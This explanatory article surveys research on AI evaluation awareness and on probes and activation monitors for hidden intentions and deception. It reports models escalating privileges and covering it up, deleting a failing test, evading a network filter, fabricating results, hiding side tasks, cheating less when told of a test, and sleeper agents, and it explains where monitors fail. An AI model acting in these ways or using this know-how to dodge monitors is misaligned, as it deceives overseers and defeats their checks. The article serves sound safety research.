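On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of being tested, although the model never said it suspected this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 real coding sessions also counted as showing awareness, but both were about designing evaluations.

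These percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting. If the tokens were independent, flagging 0.6% of them would be enough to flag 26% of transcripts. Some of the flagged descriptions also mentioned only that a task had SWE-bench's format, which a model can recognise without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct. The comparison with real use is more informative than either percentage alone, because the researchers applied the same rule to both.

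In a blackmail scenario much like the one that Gurnee and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but one NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the blackmail transcripts, however, awareness of being tested appeared less often in the NLA descriptions than in the model's own text. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. But even descriptions of tokens right beside the remark didn't mention a test, so the method can miss a suspicion that the model has just written down.

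Nobody can compare a description of a model's belief with the belief itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken the belief. Steering Opus 4.6 towards the idea of being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite prompts to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. The measure therefore changes in the expected direction, but it doesn't show how strong the belief is.

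Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be simpler, but the researchers object that the model might work this out only when asked, or might not answer honestly. A verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less chance to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the report on risks and abilities published with the model, compares NLAs, probes and follow-up questions as measures of evaluation awareness. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios but correlated only weakly with one another. They may pick up different aspects of evaluation awareness, or some may be inaccurate.

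Anthropic has used different measures for different models, so most of its figures don't form a trend. For Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic found unvoiced awareness of being tested in about 29% of test conversations and in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work. For later models, a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the awareness to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which suggests a rise.

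### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

A judge's view that evaluation awareness shaped a choice is only an interpretation, and cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic had tested this more directly on earlier models by suppressing the directions linked to evaluation awareness. In an early version of Mythos Preview, this moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users' harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

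In Mythos 5, one of three such directions had a clear effect. When Anthropic suppressed it, the model voiced fewer suspicions and behaved worse. In the most affected transcripts, it often wrote down a concern about a request and then went ahead anyway. But some control directions, taken from unrelated sentences about trains, had a comparable effect on misbehaviour. Another of the three directions may also make the model friendlier and more conversational, so its effects may not come from awareness of a test. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

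Early evidence suggests a larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. These results come from one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The model was also told about the test, and it may behave differently when it only suspects one.

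### Breaking rules and hiding it

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also describes early versions of the model that broke a rule and then covered it up. Clear cases appeared in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and Anthropic found none in the final version. Its researchers examined two of these cases with features and a verbalizer.

In the first, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found what it called a "sneaky" way to run code with extra privileges and made the code disable itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for this, to keep later file comparisons clean. As the model ran the clean-up commands, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

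In the second case, the model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. One of its searches was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the answer without revealing where it had come from. It also widened the margin of error to make the result look, as it wrote in its reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". A careful reader of that reasoning could have caught this cover-up without looking inside the model.

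Other cases left less evidence in the text. The table includes some from Mythos 5 and from an early version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, from September, describes:

| Model | What it did | What it wrote | What the verbalizer described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Used macros although the task ruled them out | A line in the code stating that it had used none | A trick to mislead a grader |
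| Mythos Preview | Deleted a test that its own change had broken | That removing a file differs from modifying it | Worry about a penalty for deleting tests |
| Mythos 5 | Split a web address into pieces to get past a filter | That it was checking whether the network worked | A trick to bypass the filter |
| Mythos 5 | Stopped an exhaustive search after one step | That no relevant papers existed | Running out of tokens, though 2.43 million remained |
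| Mythos 5.1 | Reported results from a simulation | That one strategy had won "decisively" in its runs | That it had never run the simulation |

In most of these cases, the transcripts alone show that the model broke a rule or made a false claim. The internal evidence helps to determine whether it did so knowingly. In the simulation case, the verbalizer's output described the results as fabricated, which suggests that the model lied rather than made a mistake. But the activation might have contained the fact that no code had run, even if the model hadn't connected that fact to its claim. The verbalizer could have made the connection itself.

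The evidence from different methods doesn't always match. When Mythos Preview deleted the test, descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusts the descriptions because there were so many, and suspects that its set of features was incomplete. It didn't test whether thoughts of a grader influenced the model in either of the two Mythos Preview cases in the table.

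The September card lists a pattern, seen in some transcripts, in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when the internal readings suggested that it had already decided to. Anthropic gives examples of two other patterns but not of this one, and reports no attempt to change the supposed decision or restart the model from that point. The evidence shows at most that a choice may have been readable before the reasoning, not that the choice was settled.

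### What a label like "concealment" means

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature named "concealment" may be active because a model is hiding something, reading about someone who is, or writing a thriller.

Anthropic tried to filter out such cases when it searched Mythos Preview's training transcripts. It flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, grouped them by content, and removed groups where the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying ones. This removes the most obvious false alarms but leaves harder cases in which the model's own actions are related to the feature's label.

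In one case, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active as it wrote this plan. But the verbalizer described the model as believing the request was legitimate and that leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

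The meaning of a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" is similarly uncertain. It became active when the model had to delete some files but, because of a bug, lacked the tool to do so and planned to empty them instead. Emptying them was a valid solution to the task. The feature may show that the model represented its plan as wrong, as Anthropic suggests, or it may respond more broadly to getting around a restriction.

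Steering can show what a feature does, whatever its label. In another session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature often made the model refuse to go on and call the task unsafe. If the feature had represented an intention to take the risk, strengthening it should have made the search more likely. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model carried on by ordinary means and never considered looking in memory.

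Anthropic proposes that such features represent both a forbidden action and the idea that it is bad. On this account, strengthening a feature slightly can make the model think of the action, but strengthening it much more makes the model refuse. In some other settings, moderate strengthening did make misbehaviour more common, before further strengthening led to refusals. Emotion labels were also a poor guide to behaviour. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model then deliberated less.

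Anthropic is also more cautious about NLAs in the June card for Mythos 5. It warns that a description by itself shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. To learn more than that, Anthropic combined several methods to study grader awareness in a different version of Mythos 5. In certain coding tasks used for training, NLA descriptions often referred to a grader, and probes gave higher readings on the same transcripts.

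Researchers then steered the model away from the idea of a grader. It became less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct or say that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, which suggests that it had learned these habits partly to score well with a grader. Making the training prompts look more like real use also reduced these habits but lowered the model's measured awareness of a grader only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also contribute to these habits.

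## How well could a monitor catch intentions that are never stated?

An auditor can study one odd transcript at length, but a monitor has to score every conversation as it happens, so that a developer can stop the model or bring in a person. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the text. A monitor that reads activations could detect things the text leaves out, and could give a warning before the model writes anything harmful.

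FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, built a model to show how much a text can leave out. The model used the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics. According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), it kept denying that it had a hidden goal when questioned, and admitted to one only when the prompt included a password. A monitor that saw only the denials would have no evidence that they were false.

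Probes also need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that checking every conversation with an equally capable model could double the cost, whereas a probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

### Predicting behaviour in advance

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested how much of a model's behaviour a probe can predict from the last token of the prompt. Their probes give a prediction only when their confidence is above a cut-off q. To set it, the researchers used held-out examples and looked for the lowest q that satisfies

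(right predictions with confidence of at least q) / (all predictions with confidence of at least q) ≥ 0.9

The probe made a prediction only when its confidence was high enough. It predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would refuse for 83% of requests in a mix of harmful and harmless ones, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, it predicted whether the model would decline to answer for 15% and 44% of the questions, with similar accuracy. It was much less useful for predicting whether the model would make a formatting mistake when required to answer in JSON format, giving few predictions on two datasets and none on a third.

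The best of these results are for reactions to something in the prompt, which a text-only baseline might predict nearly as well. The probes were close to random at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, and they tended to do slightly worse when the reply was long.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tracked such a prediction through the reasoning. They gave harmful requests to small reasoning models whose training in maths and science had made them less likely to refuse. After each sentence of the reasoning, they forced the model to answer, and an automatic judge labelled the answer safe or unsafe. A linear probe read the activation at the end of each sentence.

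Each method was scored by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the safe answers and rarely mislabels unsafe ones as safe. On one benchmark, the probe scored 69 out of 100 once the reasoning was complete. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the reasoning as text, scored 52, and guessing scored 27. In a smaller comparison, the probe also beat seven computer science students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up on irrelevant cues such as length.

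The probe's lead was less clear for two of DeepSeek's small models. It still had the best F1 scores, but one of the text classifiers matched or beat it on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off.

The F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably. An early warning was therefore possible but weak, and the test covered only refusals.

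### Probes for deception

Researchers first probed for hidden intentions, as opposed to open refusals, in models they had built to misbehave. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) looked for deception more generally. They trained a linear probe on a model told to be either honest or deceptive. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts, they then tested the probe on cases where the model deceived people without being told to, for example over insider trading. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the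 96% figure to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues also tested this kind of probe on newer models. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. Across 31 open models prompted to lie about trivia, detection was generally better in more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models' lies. A new probe, which read the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

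Part of this failure came from the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chat, which no longer separated lies from honest answers. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, and its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed what the lying model believed.

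The largest test so far is more encouraging. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. Some of the probes combine information from many tokens and six layers. The researchers tried them on large models working as agents, some of which had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed

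contrast = probe's score for the answer "No" − probe's score for the answer "Yes"

If the agent has done something it shouldn't have, "No" is a lie and "Yes" is true, so the contrast should be high. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor had 0.977. The difference was larger at strict thresholds. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model.

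The comparison wasn't quite even, because the text monitors were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the activations could carry traces of the secret instruction. But detecting the instruction alone would not have been enough, because steps an agent took before starting its side task counted as harmless, and a probe that flagged them would have lost accuracy.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other goals. A text monitor can't tell these denials apart without knowing which goal the model has. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. But the probabilities the models gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether they had been truthful distinguished the denials about as well, with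 a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. Much of what the probe found was therefore also available from the models' output probabilities, even though their written answers were false.

### What role-played lies teach a probe

To label a hidden intention, researchers must already know what the model believes or wants, which is what the probe is meant to detect. They can confirm that a test model is lying only if they can expose the lie in some other way. Test sets therefore leave out lies that nobody can expose, which may be the ones that matter most. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide things, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

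In 2026, several agents broke out of test environments or tried to mislead people, but real cases like these are too rare to train a probe on. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead used statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so that the label doesn't depend on which model they study. About three-quarters of their transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a scripted reply. Others come from deception games, or from models instructed or pressured to lie.

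A probe trained on examples of a model playing a liar may learn to recognise the role-play. The model may be openly following its instructions, or may adopt the false belief as part of the role. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Qwen model, trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly detected lies about others, such as history and science. The paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the template used for the lies, which was the same for every subject.

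*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, found that the choice of instructions for honesty and deception explained 70.6% of the variation in how well probes worked. One general probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the results.

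Other kinds of lie can be missing from the training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes trained on several kinds of true and false statement failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. A simple probe can therefore detect many forms of deception if it is trained on examples of each, but it could still miss a new form.

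The best evidence that probes transfer to lies nobody requested comes from several Chinese models, which sometimes give false answers about politically sensitive subjects and sometimes true ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes distinguished the false answers from the true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The researchers tested only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so they left out the half-truths that a monitor would also encounter.

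### When there is nothing to catch early

Some intentions don't exist until shortly before the model acts. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave an agent a secret, such as a password, and told it never to share the secret. A second agent then asked for it for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refused several times before giving in. Before each reply, a probe read the last token of the first agent's input.

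To prevent the probe from succeeding just by noticing the situation, Raghav compared each moment only with others from the same scenario and round. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-32B in scenarios that the probe hadn't trained on:

| What the probe had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The agent will leak the secret now | 0.96 |
| It will leak it on its next turn to write | 0.75 |
| It will leak it in this round or the next | 0.67 |
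| It will ever leak it | 0.53 |

An overseer could stop the leak at the last moment but couldn't tell in advance which agents would give in. Even the late warning may not reflect an intention to break the rule, because the probe raised an alarm at least 97% of the time when the agent had just read the secret and was about to share it, whether or not the rules allowed sharing. A text-only baseline trained on the same cases scored 0.93, so the activations added little.

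*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that take unauthorised actions. Just after an agent read the fact that would later matter, its activations predicted a violation with an AUROC of only 0.580. At the point of decision the AUROC was 0.941, but a monitor that read the agent's reasoning did slightly better. When the researchers told agents to keep the question of permission out of their reasoning, the AUROC was 0.88 for activations and 0.65 for the text monitor. Developers would most want a probe in this kind of case, although the agents were again following an instruction to conceal something.

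A harmful plan can also be spread over many steps. An agent might copy a file in one session and send it elsewhere in another, with a note in between that contains only the next instruction. If no single run of the model represents the whole plan, even a perfect probe can't find it. The probe could still detect a suspicious step, but so could a monitor that reads the agent's actions.

In other models, the intention is only a disposition. A sleeper agent's weights determine how it will respond to its trigger, but its activations may contain no trace of that response until the trigger arrives. Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar in a model they had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the prompt identified the user as a business customer, but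 only 2% of the same denials when it identified the user as a free customer. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, and that this persona may not represent itself as having the goal. A developer who tested the model only with free-customer prompts could therefore miss the goal.

### A million conversations

Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that ten conversations in a million involve a hidden harmful intention, and that a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

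real cases flagged = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

harmless cases flagged = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Shutting down every conversation that sets off an alarm would interrupt 10,000 harmless ones to stop nine or ten harmful ones. But if alarms were used only to choose which conversations to review, they would reduce the number from a million to about 10,000.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes. The table assumes that it also catches 95% of the real cases it sees:

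| Monitor | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second check wrongly flags 1% of the remaining harmless cases | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Raghav paired the probe with a second check that read the same input as text. With a limit on how many harmless runs could be halted, the probe alone stopped 10 of 38 leaks and the best pair stopped 9. A second check is more likely to help if it has different information, such as a draft of the reply, or if a person does it.

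The 95% in this example is also optimistic. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified information with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. Such a monitor would catch about two of the ten bad conversations and still flag 10,000 harmless ones. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, but a monitor for rare events can use only the strictest ones.

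In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe for whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold intended to allow at most 5% false alarms. The test was small, and it was unusually strict because each case included ten attempts at the same task and a false alarm in any of them counted.

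Repeated checks cause the same problem in ordinary use. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a false alarm rate of 5% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 40% after ten checks. In Raghav's experiment, 59% of the runs that never leaked had at least one false alarm, with typically 23 checks per run.

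Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of harmless data. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is no higher than α, a developer needs at least

m = log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. For a rate of 5%, that is 59. To reduce the false alarms in the example to about ten in a million, α would have to be 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 cases. The threshold will also hold only if those cases resemble the ones that the monitor later sees. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but their actual rates on new cases were 18.7% and 20%.

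### Training on a probe's output

A developer who can detect unwanted reasoning may want to train the model to stop producing it. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) did this for reasoning that continues after the model can already answer correctly. Their method, ProFIL, uses forced answering to find the first step from which the model answers correctly, and labels every later step as empty. They then train an attention probe to recognise those empty steps.

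During reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each problem and normally earns a reward r for a correct one. ProFIL changes the reward to

r′ = r if the probe's average score is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

It also excludes high-scoring attempts from directly updating the model. The model can therefore learn only from correct attempts with little empty reasoning. These are the results for two small models, each covering two of the tasks, compared with the same training without the filter:

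| Task | Reasoning flagged as empty | Final accuracy | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| Programming | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 12,382 → 11,875 |
| Using tools | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% | 1,248 → 1,018 |
| General knowledge | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% | 4,973 → 5,240 |

Parekh and Goyal describe this as a reduction of 11% to 100%, but the 100% corresponds to three responses out of 500. Only programming shows a large and clear effect. GPT-4.1, which judged the programming responses without seeing the probe's scores, rated 73% as free of empty reasoning, up from 49%. Penalizing length shortened responses but increased the share that the probe flagged. The paper also reports a gain in programming accuracy from 30% to 37%, but this compares the best scores during training. By the end of training, the filtered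 model was slightly less accurate. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The objection to training on a probe's output is that a model can lower its score either by stopping the unwanted behaviour or by continuing it in a form the probe doesn't recognise. Earlier research has found that training against an activation monitor sometimes produces the second result. A low score after such training is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score before it, and the developer may have lost a working monitor.

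ProFIL has a safeguard against this. Its probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the same text, so the model in training can change its score only by changing what it writes. On programming responses, the original probe still separated empty from useful reasoning perfectly after training, and a new probe trained on the updated model measured a similar reduction in empty reasoning.

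The same safeguard would make ProFIL unsuitable for finding hidden intentions. If the trained model acquired an intention but never wrote it down, the intention would be in that model's own activations and could not be detected from the frozen copy. To find it, a probe would have to read the trained model's activations directly, and training can change those. A developer could still use one probe for training and keep another only for monitoring. The second would be more trustworthy but not fully independent, because training that hides something from one probe may also hide it from others that rely on the same features.
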